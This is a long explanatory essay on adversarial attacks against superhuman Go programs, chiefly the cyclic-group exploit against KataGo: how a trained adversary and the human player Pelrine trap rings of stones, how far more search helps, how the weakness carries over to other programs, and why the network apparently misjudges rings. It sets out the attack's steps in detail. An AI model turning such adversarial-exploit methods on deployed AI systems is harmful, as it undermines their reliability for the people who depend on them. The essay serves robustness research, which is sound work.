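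The adversary trained on boards as small as 7 by 7, but the finished version forms rings and wins with them only on boards of at least 12 by 12. Tseng and colleagues later overlaid the final positions of rings from many of its wins on the full board and found that their shape hardly changed between 16 and 4,096 visits.

### What more search repairs

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, but this alone doesn't prove that KataGo judges rings any better. With more search, the adversary also predicts KataGo's replies less accurately, and KataGo becomes less like most of the opponents the adversary trained against. KataGo might also form fewer rings without defending them any better.

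Wang and colleagues therefore tested the same positions with different amounts of search. They took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. They chose positions with clear right and wrong moves, since in many others KataGo could postpone the decision by making a threat elsewhere. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. This is good evidence that search corrects many of the errors, although the sample is small and hand-picked.

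However, the adversary also learned to set longer traps. The researchers compared 25 of the earlier version's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 of the final version's wins at ten million visits. The average number of moves to capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But the two samples differed in both the adversary and the amount of search KataGo used, and the wins at ten million visits come from games where the trap was well hidden. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the increase came from the adversary's learning.

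The shortest traps did disappear at higher visit counts. Six of the games at 1,600 visits had a moves-to-capture of three, while no game at ten million visits had one below five. KataGo solved five of the six three-move positions when Wang and colleagues gave it 500,000 visits. It got the last one wrong at one million visits and right at 2.5 million.

They then took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost at one million visits, again from the last moment when it could have won, and gave it one billion visits to find the right move. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. The result means that once a good enough trap is in place, no practical amount of search reliably gets KataGo out of it. KataGo might still win some games at this setting, because with a billion visits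 on every turn it might never have reached these positions.

The attacker has an advantage because, as Tseng and colleagues point out, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. The number of possible continuations multiplies with every move of depth, so making the trap a few moves longer can cancel out a very large increase in search. KataGo could still cope by concentrating its search around the ring, but the network that guides the search treats the ring as safe (a later section explains why) and directs most visits elsewhere.

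### How weak the adversary is

Tony Wang, the novice who had beaten the pass adversary, also won both his games against the cyclic adversary, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. These wins were comfortable but much closer than his earlier ones, which were by more than 250 points each, according to *Human games* on the project's website. The cyclic adversary has evidently learned a little more ordinary Go, because it has to capture a group and hold some territory.

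The adversary was again at a disadvantage because it predicted his moves with KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of him would have helped much, because the attack works poorly even against some other versions of KataGo. They also put the adversary on the KGS Go server for a month, where anyone could play it. It played more than 2,300 games with the same disadvantage, and the server ranked it at around 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

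Elo ratings can't describe a player like this. Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 5,120 with 4,096 visits. A player who beats it in 97.3% of games should be rated some 620 points higher, at around 5,740, or 1,900 points above the best human in 2022. Yet the adversary loses to novices, who would have no chance against KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues had expected loops like this to become rare among very strong players. One of the players in this loop is very weak, so the result doesn't directly contradict their expectation, but it does mean that KataGo's victories over strong opponents are weak evidence of how it will do against an odd, weak one.

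### Other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without training it further, against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits a move, and ELF OpenGo used 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, about the point where KataGo becomes superhuman. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

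These rates are low, but an ordinary 17 kyu player would win none of these games, and the best humans almost never beat either program. The adversary was also still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its predictions must often have been wrong. The wins are too few to show whether one program is more vulnerable than the other, but they indicate that the weakness extends beyond KataGo's code and any one network, so an attacker could develop an exploit on an open program and try it on a closed one. Tseng and colleagues saw a similar rate, 2.5%, when they ran the same adversary against a program they had built on a different type of network.

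The attack works better against some versions of KataGo than others. An adversary trained against the final network also did well against the snapshot from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but poorly against the very early one. In another comparison, adversaries trained against the final network and the quarter-way snapshot each did better against the version they were trained on, even when the other version was the weaker player. Wang and colleagues conclude that each version has weaknesses of its own. Capturing a ring may work against many programs but require different details for each. A person can adjust those details during a match, which a fixed adversary can't do, and Pelrine went on to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero by hand.

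## Human players who learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the cyclic exploit by studying records of the adversary's games. He then beat KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help during play. The adversary had therefore found a plan that a person can understand and adapt, not just a sequence of moves that happens to work against one network.

Pelrine is an amateur, which in Go means only that he holds no professional rank. The February 2023 LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* tentatively concludes from his record in the American Go Association's database that he was a 6 dan when he was active. Very few amateurs are stronger. The post compares his level to that of an international master in chess, the title just below grandmaster.

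### From the bait to the resignation

In one game Wang and colleagues published, Pelrine played White against KataGo running at 100,000 visits per move. He first built a small group in the upper right of the board, where KataGo could be expected to surround it. This inner group was in place by move 36.

The LessWrong post recommends an inner group with barely enough room to live. In the game Pelrine annotated for the team, the adversary used a dead group, so either kind can serve as bait. A living group helps the attacker because the program can't save its ring by capturing the bait.

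KataGo then had to close the ring, and by move 95 Pelrine had arranged the stones so that filling the last gap was its best move. Playing better Go in the ordinary sense would therefore not have kept KataGo out of the trap.

The attacker next surrounds the ring from outside, which Pelrine had done by move 122. According to the post, a loose chain of stones is enough. The chain doesn't need eyes of its own as long as the ring can't break through it to the rest of the board. An attacker can also begin this step late, using dead stones left in an area the program controls.

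After that, the attacker fills the ring's liberties. The attacker can win this race even if they seem too slow by the usual count, because the program spends many of its turns elsewhere. These are often the small, safe moves that Go programs play when they are far ahead, and each one gives the attacker a free move. A few of the program's moves make threats that need an answer, so the attacker has to judge which moves to ignore. By move 210, KataGo could no longer save any of its stones in the upper right, and it resigned.

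Meanwhile, the attacker also has to hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game. Under area scoring, the program loses a point for each captured stone and the attacker normally gains one, so capturing a ring of 40 stones is worth at least 80 points. An attacker who is 100 points behind elsewhere could capture such a ring and still lose.

Wang and colleagues published key positions from four of Pelrine's wins, and the attack took a similar course in each.

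| Opponent | Bait or frame of the ring in place by | Ring surrounded by | Program resigned at |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| KataGo bot on KGS, even game | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| KataGo bot on KGS, given nine stones | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

Against Leela Zero, Pelrine took a risk at move 95 by passing up a safe connecting move to start the encirclement immediately. Even at move 156, with the ring surrounded, Leela Zero could have saved it by capturing one of the groups outside. In the even game on KGS, the ring was lost by move 189, although it still had several liberties, and the bot played on until Pelrine had captured the ring.

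### How often it worked

Pelrine measured his success rate against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that someone outside the team ran on the KGS server and the strongest bot available there at the time. Under the server's normal conditions for human players, he won 14 of 15 games. With so few games, the result is compatible with a true win rate from about 68% to almost 100%. This uncertainty hardly matters, since a 6 dan amateur playing normally would expect to lose all 15.

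Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. The nine stones made the attack slightly more awkward because they surrounded the bait from the start. By move 141, he had closed his outer wall, but it was full of defects. The bot could easily have made two eyes inside the wall or captured some of the stones that held it together, but it did neither, so Pelrine's plan did not depend on a sound wall.

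The wins at 100,000 visits rule out the explanation that the KGS bot lost because it wasn't searching enough. These games show that a person can win at that setting, but they don't establish how often.

Pelrine also had less to work with than the adversary. He couldn't look up a program's likely replies in its network, and he beat Leela Zero without first playing thousands of practice games against it.

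### Other players and other programs

Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the attack by hand against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Sai is an open-source program descended from Leela Zero, and FineArt belongs to the Chinese company Tencent. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), an explainer from CHAI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, links to example games against Sai and FineArt and to a video that teaches the method.

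In February 2023, a member of the team commented on the LessWrong post that a video on the Chinese site Bilibili showed FineArt and Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, misjudging positions with rings in them. The team member pointed out that these positions were prepared, so the video didn't prove that an attacker could reach one from an empty board. By July, somebody had done so against FineArt. The person who posted the video also appears to have repeated Pelrine's nine-stone wins against several versions of KataGo.

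David Wu, KataGo's developer, joined the same discussion. He had set up ring positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent replication of AlphaZero, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He thought that differences in style might make some programs more likely than others to form a ring, but that it mattered more that the adversary had trained only against KataGo. He therefore saw the adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo as weak evidence of how safe those programs are, and the wins by human players support him.

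The replications are mostly individual games, and people are more likely to publish a win than failed attempts. These games are good evidence that several separately trained programs share the weakness and that a person can exploit it in a real game, but we can't use them to judge whether, for example, Sai is harder to beat this way than KataGo.

### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one at a television studio in Seoul. Pelrine had beaten KataGo without a handicap more than three years earlier, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* was wrong to call Shin the first human to defeat it. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) makes the narrower and more defensible claim that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though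 with two handicap stones.

The terms favoured Shin in other ways too. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours of thinking time per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while he thought. The newspaper valued the two stones at about 17 points.

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. He had hoped to win all three games, but later said that after this loss even one win looked difficult. In the second game, he chose the Flying Dagger, a long opening sequence that settles a large part of the board early and so leaves KataGo less room to catch up. He came under heavy pressure in the middle of the game and for a time thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points after 221 moves. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대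 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits a strategy of building territory and avoiding fights.

All of this looks like ordinary, very good Go. Shin's wins were close, whereas capturing a ring usually shifts the score so far that the game ends in a resignation or a margin of 80 points or more. Only his opening, the Flying Dagger, might suggest otherwise. In the LessWrong discussion, the team member had listed it, alongside ladders, among the known weaknesses of Go programs, but added that developers had since dealt with these weaknesses, so nobody could use them to beat KataGo consistently. Shin reportedly chose the opening because it shrinks the board.

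Shin's two wins were both by less than his starting lead, so KataGo gained ground on him even in the games it lost. The margins probably overstate KataGo's superiority a little, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to keep the position simple. Still, nothing in the match suggests that Shin would beat KataGo on even terms.

His approach was almost the opposite of Pelrine's. According to 羊城晚报, when KataGo leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents assume it has already worked out a reply, so top players avoid a fight. This is usually sensible, but in the cyclic exploit KataGo leaves its ring undefended because it has misjudged the danger, and a player who trusts its judgement will miss the chance to capture. Pelrine could attack with confidence because he had learned from the adversary's games where KataGo makes this mistake.

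### Carrying out, avoiding and discovering the attack

The people known to have carried out the attack seem to be strong players, and according to the LessWrong post, its readers probably couldn't do it themselves. The instructions are short, but following them means keeping a large group contained while holding territory elsewhere and answering real threats. The attack is known to work for a player at Pelrine's level, 6 dan, though the minimum may be lower. The adversary succeeds with a novice's general skill, but it has practiced extensively against KataGo and has access to KataGo's network, and a person has to make up for lacking both.

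Avoiding the trap takes far less skill than setting it. Other novices besides Tony Wang beat the adversary while it was on KGS. KGS users also ran their own Go programs against it, and it caught those programs with the cyclic exploit. Wang and colleagues say a human would easily see and avoid the trap. These games tested beginners only against the adversary, which plays the rest of the game badly. A beginner would certainly lose to Pelrine, but probably not by ignoring a surrounded group for a hundred moves while believing it was safe.

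Nobody is known to have discovered the attack without a machine. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it to analyse their own games. Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the weakness in that time, although some players had noticed related problems, which the next section describes.

People on LessWrong disagreed about who had really beaten KataGo. One commenter found it misleading to credit humans, because a program had found the strategy using a sizeable fraction of the computation that went into KataGo. The post's author compared the attack to preparation in chess. A player might study Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, find a refutation of an opening Carlsen likes and beat him with it. The author argued that the player would still have won the game, wherever the idea came from. The commenter replied that questioning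 a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times would be a borderline case.

The chess comparison is fair for the games themselves, since Pelrine had to find every move at the board, but it doesn't help with the question of foresight. His wins are evidence that a strong player can use the weakness once someone has pointed it out, but not that anyone would have found it unaided. Finding it took a large training run, but a strong player can now learn the method from a video.

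## What Go experts knew before the attack

There is no record of anyone beating a strong Go program by capturing a ring of stones before the adversary did so in November 2022. But Go players had spent years collecting programs' mistakes, and David Wu, KataGo's developer, later wrote that well before the attack he had seen several programs misjudge rings.

### Weaknesses that players had already found

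An appendix to the paper by Wang and colleagues lists the known weaknesses of Go programs, based largely on discussions with Wu. The most basic one concerns ladders, chases in which every move threatens capture, which are often the first tactic beginners learn. A ladder crosses the board diagonally, and neither player has a real choice of moves. The defender escapes only if the ladder runs into friendly stones, which may be dozens of moves away on the far side of the board. Many programs misjudged ladders even when they searched thousands of positions per move.

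Wu dealt with ladders by writing conventional code that works out which stones a ladder can capture and passes the answer to KataGo's network. In *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, he admitted that KataGo "cheats" in this way. He explained that the network still doesn't understand ladders, so it can misjudge the moves leading up to one and miss the rare cases where a player should play out a ladder that fails. He thought Go programs might still not be clearly superhuman if the game had contained something like ladders but slightly more common and harder to compute.

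Programs also miscounted the liberties of very large groups. In *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* (2019), a player described a game in which Leela Zero estimated its chance of winning as high as 90% while missing the danger of filling one of its own liberties. Raising the search to 10,000 playouts didn't help. Wu reduced this problem by giving KataGo's network liberty counts as input, but they only help once a group is close to capture, which is too late for many rings.

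Programs had a different problem with the Flying Dagger, the opening that Shin Jin-seo later chose against KataGo. In some of its variations, a player has to find an unusual move to avoid falling behind, and programs missed it. Wu added a large collection of these variations to KataGo's training. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server (OGS) forum, he warned that KataGo's smaller and older networks could still be very bad at this opening.

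The appendix also mentions mirror Go, where one player copies the other's moves diagonally across the board. Programs usually have no special defence against this, but over a long game they tend to find a good move that happens to break the symmetry, so the trick works only occasionally.

Players found many such errors while studying real games. According to a user in the OGS thread, the positions Wu added to KataGo's training usually came from professional games in which a human had found a better move than KataGo's analysis did. In *Go Lives*, Lantz quotes a member of the Computer Go Discord, an online chat group, as saying that the group welcomes examples of genuine errors and that these usually come from very complicated fights. Looking for errors this way tends to turn up positions that arise when both sides are trying to play well, and rarely those that only a very odd opponent would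 aim for.

Some discoveries were accidental. In *a rare katago l&d issue* (2021), a 2 dan amateur wondered why KataGo, playing Black against itself, had resigned. The player found that Black had just missed a chance to kill a large white group. KataGo's analysis put White 30 to 50 points ahead, and favoured Black only once the player had played the variation to the end. Wu replied that when a network's first judgement is wrong, the search's ability to correct it is "surprisingly limited". He expected more training to fix the problem eventually. More than a year before the cyclic attack, he had described in general terms why a deep search might not correct the network's mistakes.

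### A position built to make KataGo fail

Michael Dennis was more deliberate in building the position with the separate black columns, where Black wins by answering every white move in the right gap. The final version of Wang and colleagues' paper reports that KataGo, playing both sides, loses with Black 40% of the time, down from 48% in the first version. Both rates are high for a position that human players find easy.

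Wang and colleagues compare the task to "cliff walking", a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which a program has to walk along the edge of a cliff and a single wrong step ruins the attempt. Even a small error rate is therefore serious. If Black had to give 25 correct answers in a row and got each one right 98% of the time, Black would slip at least once in about 40% of games. These numbers are hypothetical and were not measured from KataGo.

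Dennis had shown that a person could deliberately construct a position that KataGo misplays. But KataGo's difficulty in that position is keeping the columns connected, which has little to do with judging a ring. Wang and colleagues also point out that positions a program misplays are easier to find if they don't have to be reached by normal play.

A 2022 machine search had a similar limitation. Lan and colleagues added two carefully chosen moves to a board and made KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits. But KataGo's network also takes the most recent moves as input, so the added moves implied that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move. Wang and colleagues objected that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could just make it resign.

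### What David Wu had seen

On 18 December 2022, less than three weeks after the cyclic attack became public, Wu wrote in an *Ars Technica* article about Go that he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero "a couple years ago" and that both had "tons of trouble with cyclic groups". He said such programs often misjudged "two-headed dragon" positions, as they did ladders. He thought the adversary was new because nobody had built a program to play for such positions before.

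He was a little more specific in early 2023, in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread RobertJasiek started on the same forum. He said the weakness was discovered in "like 2020 or 2021" and that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo at about that time. He didn't say who had noticed it first. If his dates are right, he ran the tests one to three years before the attack.

A two-headed dragon is a ring of stones that lives without a normal eye. An empty point surrounded by separate strings is usually a false eye, meaning that the opponent can threaten one string and force the owner to fill the point. In a two-headed dragon, two strings together encircle a living enemy group, and both touch the same two false eyes. If the opponent plays on one of these points, each string still has a liberty at the other, so the move captures nothing and the new stone has no liberties. Most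 rules forbid such a move, and the opponent can never capture either string.

Lin (2016), writing for the European Go Federation, describes an example from a Korean league game between two top professionals, Kim Jiseok and Choi Cheolhan. Kim's white stones seemed to have no real eye, but they lived by encircling a living black group, and their survival ruined Choi's large framework in that part of the board. Kim still lost. Lin says the great majority of players will never see this shape in their own games.

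The rings that the adversary captures look similar but lack the two safe points. Players knew the two-headed dragon mainly as a curious way for a group to survive. A player who tested a program with this in mind might worry that it would mistake a living ring for a dead one. The exploit depends on the opposite error, where the program treats a dying ring as safe. Wu had evidently looked beyond the special case, since he described a problem with cyclic groups in general. He thinks the networks count a ring's liberties more than once, a theory that the next section examines.

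Wu wrote both posts from memory after the attack, and their dates are imprecise. They are still fairly good evidence because they agree with each other, name particular programs, and don't flatter him, since they imply that he had known about a serious flaw that KataGo still had in 2022. He said the flaw had remained because rings are so rare in professional games that it was hard to find enough natural examples to train on, and that the adversary's games now supplied them.

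Wu also commented in the *Ars Technica* thread on the pass exploit on 7 November 2022, before the cyclic attack, so hindsight can't have influenced what he wrote. The pass exploit worked only against KataGo with little or no search. He saw a "decent chance" that this would improve if the researchers optimised the exploit further, but he was unsure by how much. He was right that more effort might produce a stronger attack, but he was talking about the pass exploit, which never worked against deep search, and he didn't mention rings. The thread was about early passing, so his silence doesn't prove that the idea hadn't occurred to him.

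Wang and colleagues write that they did not know about the weakness until they had trained the cyclic adversary, and that it "was also not known that this weakness could be consistently exploited". This is compatible with Wu's account. Wu knew that programs misjudged rings, but apparently neither he nor the team knew that an opponent could produce these rings in game after game.

### From a misjudged position to an attack

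To foresee the cyclic exploit, an expert would have had to notice that a program misjudges a ring of stones in a set-up position, and then predict that an opponent could create one from an empty board against a program playing to win. The expert would also have needed a method for doing this repeatedly and capturing enough stones to decide the game.

For rings, the record before November 2022 contains only the noticing. For early passing, people had gone all the way.

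| | Passing too early | Dennis's columns | Rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone saw a program misjudge the position | Yes | Yes | Yes, in about 2020 or 2021 |
| Someone realised that an opponent could force it from an empty board | Yes | No record | No record |
| Someone found a repeatable way to force it | Yes, against a bot on OGS | No record | Not before the adversary |

The evidence on early passing comes from a former OGS moderator, who wrote in the *Potential rank inflation* thread in November 2022. A couple of years earlier, the moderator had dealt with a cheat who found a way to make a bot pass too soon and used it from several accounts. When a second person started using the trick, the moderator shut down the affected bots for a few days until someone fixed them. Another user claimed to have discovered the trick against Leela Zero more than a year before. The moderator withheld the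 technical details, so the cheat's method may have differed from the pass exploit against KataGo. Even so, the reports bear on Wang and colleagues' statement that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously exploited the vulnerabilities in their paper. That statement is more likely to be true of the cyclic-group exploit than of the pass exploit.

People had also exploited other weaknesses. A user in the same OGS thread said that some specialists could force Leela Zero into ladders. Another recalled a bot that used an unorthodox opening called the Black Hole to win many games on a server for Go programs. So human players could build a strategy around a program's blind spot, at least when the program was weaker than KataGo or the blind spot was familiar.

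The cyclic weakness would have been a much more valuable discovery than the others that Wang and colleagues list. They give three reasons why it stands out: it affects the best programs even when they search very deeply, exploiting it consistently gives the attacker a winning advantage, and the attacker doesn't have to reproduce an exact position or sequence. In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team contrasts this with finding a game that a program has lost and replaying the important moves.

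Once the adversary's games were public, players caught up quickly. On 18 December 2022, a 5 dan player in the *Ars Technica* thread analysed one of the games and suggested that ordinary players might learn to do the same. On OGS, someone described the method as surrounding KataGo's ring from inside and outside, but noted that forcing KataGo to form a big ring was "another question". Later in that discussion, a user reported beating a KataGo bot that used only 50 playouts a move. This is probably the game that a participant in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* attributed to a 5 kyu player about two months earlier. KataGo isn't superhuman at 50 playouts, but it is still far stronger than a 5 kyu player. Before the attack, people seem to have lacked the idea more than the skill to use it, at least against a program with little search.

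In the OGS thread, Wu advised another user to think of the problem as a "consistent misevaluation" rather than a weakness. He argued that someone who knows how a program misjudges a position can easily guess how it will act. If KataGo evaluates a ring as safe, it will play elsewhere while an opponent closes in. But Wu had known about the misevaluation for at least a year before the attack, and there is no sign that he had worked out this consequence in advance. His argument also covers only what KataGo does once the ring exists, not how to make KataGo build one.

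### Why nobody tried it with rings

The most obvious explanation is that large rings are rare. Wu estimates that they occur naturally in fewer than one in a thousand games, not counting rings that are already safe for other reasons. He says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Most players therefore had no chance to see KataGo misjudge one. One OGS user argued that the blind spot was very difficult to find because no decent human player would let an opponent build such a position. The game between Kim and Choi is a counterexample, though a rare one by Wu's account.

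The problem's rarity probably made it seem unimportant to the people who already knew about it, though it doesn't explain why they did nothing with it. A weakness that affects one game in a thousand hardly changes a program's results in ordinary play, and some of KataGo's other blind spots had disappeared with more training. This reasoning fails when an opponent is looking for the weakness, because the frequency of a position in past games is a poor guide to how often a determined opponent can bring it about. FAR AI notes that positions with rings are normally very rare, but the adversary seems to produce them.

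Human players also tend to assume that a strong opponent sees simple dangers. Pelrine told the Financial Times that a person would easily have spotted the threat to the ring, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go Playing AI*. Players sensibly don't plan on a professional overlooking a nearly complete encirclement, and they may have assumed that KataGo wouldn't overlook one either. The amateur who found KataGo's error in 2021 was fairly confident of having checked all the variations, but "wouldn't have dared to post this" if KataGo's evaluation hadn't eventually changed. This explanation fits Wu less well, since Wu knew that strong networks failed at ladders, a beginner's tactic.

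The attack also looks bad at first because the adversary starts by falling far behind. Anyone who tried something similar and checked the game with KataGo, a standard analysis tool, would have thought the plan was hopeless. The evaluation often changes only one move before the capture, so a player who gave up early would have seen no sign that the attack was about to work. This is probably the best explanation for why nobody found it by chance, though there is no direct evidence that any players began such an attack and gave up.

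Nobody can tell even roughly how many people had looked for a weakness in KataGo, because failed attempts leave no record. The cheats and ladder specialists show that some players did look for ways to beat programs, but most of KataGo's users wanted a sparring partner or a reliable analysis of their own games, and those who reported its errors wanted Wu to fix them. In the OGS thread, one user wrote in November 2022 that they would love to see a "true" adversarial attack on KataGo but weren't sure that it was possible. No human player could have matched the adversary's million games against KataGo. Further machine searches have since found a weakness that isn't on Wang and colleagues' list, which FAR AI calls the "gift attack" because KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs.

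## Why the network misjudges a ring of stones

David Wu thinks KataGo's network counts a ring's liberties several times over and so rates the ring as far safer than it is. He gave this explanation in early 2023, in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. It fits well with what happens when someone edits a ring position by hand, but a program with a different kind of network later turned out to have the same weakness.

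### Passing counts from stone to stone

In 2022, KataGo used a convolutional network, which is built from layers of small local filters. Information spreads through it from each point to its neighbours, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. He thinks the network learned to pass running totals of liberties along the group. For example, a count of three arriving from the east at a stone with one liberty of its own would continue west as four.

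As a formula, the count that stone $s$ passes to its neighbour $t$ at step $k$ is

$$m_k(s \to t) = \ell(s) + \sum_{u \neq t} m_{k-1}(u \to s)$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the number of liberties at stone $s$, the sum runs over the group's stones next to $s$ except $t$, and all counts start at zero. Leaving out $t$ keeps a count from going straight back to the stone that sent it. To find the group's total, a stone adds its own liberties to the counts it receives from all sides.

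If the group branches but never closes on itself, only one route connects any two stones, so the count includes each stone's liberties only once. An empty point that touches two stones of the group would still count twice. Wu's version corrects the total by subtracting a penalty for such points, which a network can compute locally.

In a ring, a count of liberties can return to its starting stone and keep going. Suppose 12 stones form a closed loop with three liberties. If the stones were in a straight line, the count would reach three and stop at the end. In the loop, it returns to its starting stone after 12 steps with a value of three, and the formula has no way to detect the repeat. The count gains three on every lap, reaching six after 24 steps and nine after 36. Another count travels the opposite way, so a stone that adds the two gets at least six after one lap and twelve after two.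 KataGo's 2022 network had 40 blocks with two convolutions each, enough for six laps.

KataGo also has global pooling, which Wu's description leaves out. Global pooling computes averages and maxima over the whole board, but these don't show which stones are connected, so they are little help in recognising a ring.

To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it has already included. Wu points out that programmers often forget this step too. A routine that follows connections without marking where it has been works on branching structures but fails on loops. The correct method uses more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn, and in ordinary games it would almost never make a difference. At Wu's estimate of fewer than one vulnerable large ring in a thousand games, KataGo's roughly 57 million training games would have included up to 57,000 with such a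 ring. Even that many examples would have had little influence on a network learning from a thousand times as many games without one.

Small rings, such as the stones around a single-point eye, don't cause the problem, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and it appears in practically every game.

Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and a shortage of examples are together the main reason the network misjudges the ring, even if details such as the formula were wrong. In a later comment he described the counting procedure as a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

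Wu was replying to people discussing the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. The post's author had been certain that any strong Go program would learn what a liberty is. Wu answered that two concepts fit ordinary games almost equally well: the number of different empty points next to a group, and a running total of those points. The first is mathematically neater, but the second is easier to compute.

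### Breaking the ring

The post's author doubted that miscounting fully explained the error, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supported his view, since KataGo fails specifically when there is a large ring. He had compared positions in which a group surrounds enemy stones and links back to itself with positions in which the enemy stones are just as surrounded but a diagonal cut stops the surrounding stones from linking up. KataGo consistently misjudged the first kind and had no trouble with the second. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside.

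Those comparisons are also evidence against the simpler explanation that the network has learned to treat any group encircling an enemy as safe, because the two kinds of position have the same encirclement and differ only in the link.

Wang and colleagues made similar edits under tighter control. They took a position from a game one of them had played against KataGo and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. The score changed by at most a point, while the best next moves, every group's liberties and its status as alive or dead stayed the same. In a simpler position they built by hand, they swapped the colours of two neighbouring stones, and not even the score changed. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated each position completely differently after the edit. Since the true number of liberties was the same, the network must have been reacting to the ring itself.

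KataGo also misjudges some rings with one stone missing, although the counting theory, read literally, predicts that a gap would stop the count. Like human players, a strong network has to treat stones as connected if the opponent can't separate them, so it may count across a gap that the owner can close at any time. In Wu's edited positions, enemy stones had already cut the ring, which would explain why the error disappeared there.

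### The channels that respond to rings

Wang and colleagues also examined the values inside the 2022 network. Each layer produces 256 channels, which are grids with one number for each point on the board. The team ran the network without search on ring positions and their edited versions, then compared these numbers. They also compared the 2022 network with eight other versions, four earlier and four later. The last two had trained on some ring positions and judged certain rings better.

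Up to about layer 11, the versions hardly differed in how they processed a ring. The newest version then diverged, gradually at first, then sharply from about layers 21 and 22. In layer 26, two or three channels stood out because their values differed between versions across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the team compared a ring with a broken ring in the 2022 network alone. So breaking the ring and training on rings had similar effects on the same part of the network.

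As a check, the team took a position where the ring was already broken and changed a stone that did not affect it. The channels showed nothing unusual. They responded, but more faintly, in a pair of positions where the ring was alive. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response was weaker because the group would have been safe even without the illusion created by the ring. However, the other position in that pair contained a ring that its owner could still complete, and the network may have treated it as nearly closed.

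This is good evidence that the network represents rings differently from other groups, but it isn't direct evidence of double counting. A running total should show up at the stones of the ring, but these channels change over the whole board. They more likely carry a result that the network has already computed and then spread by global pooling. Wang and colleagues also say that layer 26 may not be where the problem starts, since the differences between versions begin earlier. They did not alter the channels to see whether the evaluation changed. If they had copied the channels' values from a broken ring into the same network as it evaluated an intact one, a corrected evaluation would have shown that the channels help cause the error.

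Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's network, wrote on LessWrong that one group of researchers had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but made little progress. She thought it probably would not be very hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

Researchers could test Wu's theory by training a small extra output, on ordinary groups only, to read liberty counts from the network's internal values, and then applying it to rings. If Wu is right, its counts for rings should be too high, and the excess should be greater for short rings than for long ones with the same number of liberties, because a count travels around a short ring more times in the same number of layers.

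### What the liberty inputs leave unexplained

KataGo's inputs give liberty counts up to three, so they would have included the correct count of three for the ring in the illustration above. The double counting can directly cause errors only for groups with four or more liberties.

That explains part of the problem. A ring can be beyond saving while it still has several liberties, as in Pelrine's even game against the KGS bot, and at that stage the inputs don't show the danger. But KataGo often still puts its chance of winning above 99% until one move before the capture, when the ring is down to its last liberties and the inputs show this. Wu's theory has to explain why the network gives this correct information so little weight.

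One possible reason is that a group with few liberties isn't always in danger. A group with two eyes needs no other liberties, and a group with two liberties may be about to capture its attackers. The network therefore has to weigh the liberty count against other signs of safety, and it may be getting those wrong as well. If it passes information about eyes along a group in the same way, it could count a ring's only eye twice, once from each direction, and evaluate the group as permanently safe. Nobody has tested this, but it would fit Wang and colleagues' summary that the network judges rings to be very safe "regardless of the actual situation".

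### A transformer with the same weakness

Every program known to be vulnerable in 2023 had a convolutional network, or probably had one in the case of closed-source programs such as FineArt and Golaxy. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network originally designed for images. A single transformer layer can combine information from every part of the board, so the information doesn't have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. Wu had written that he had "genuinely no idea" how such a network would handle rings.

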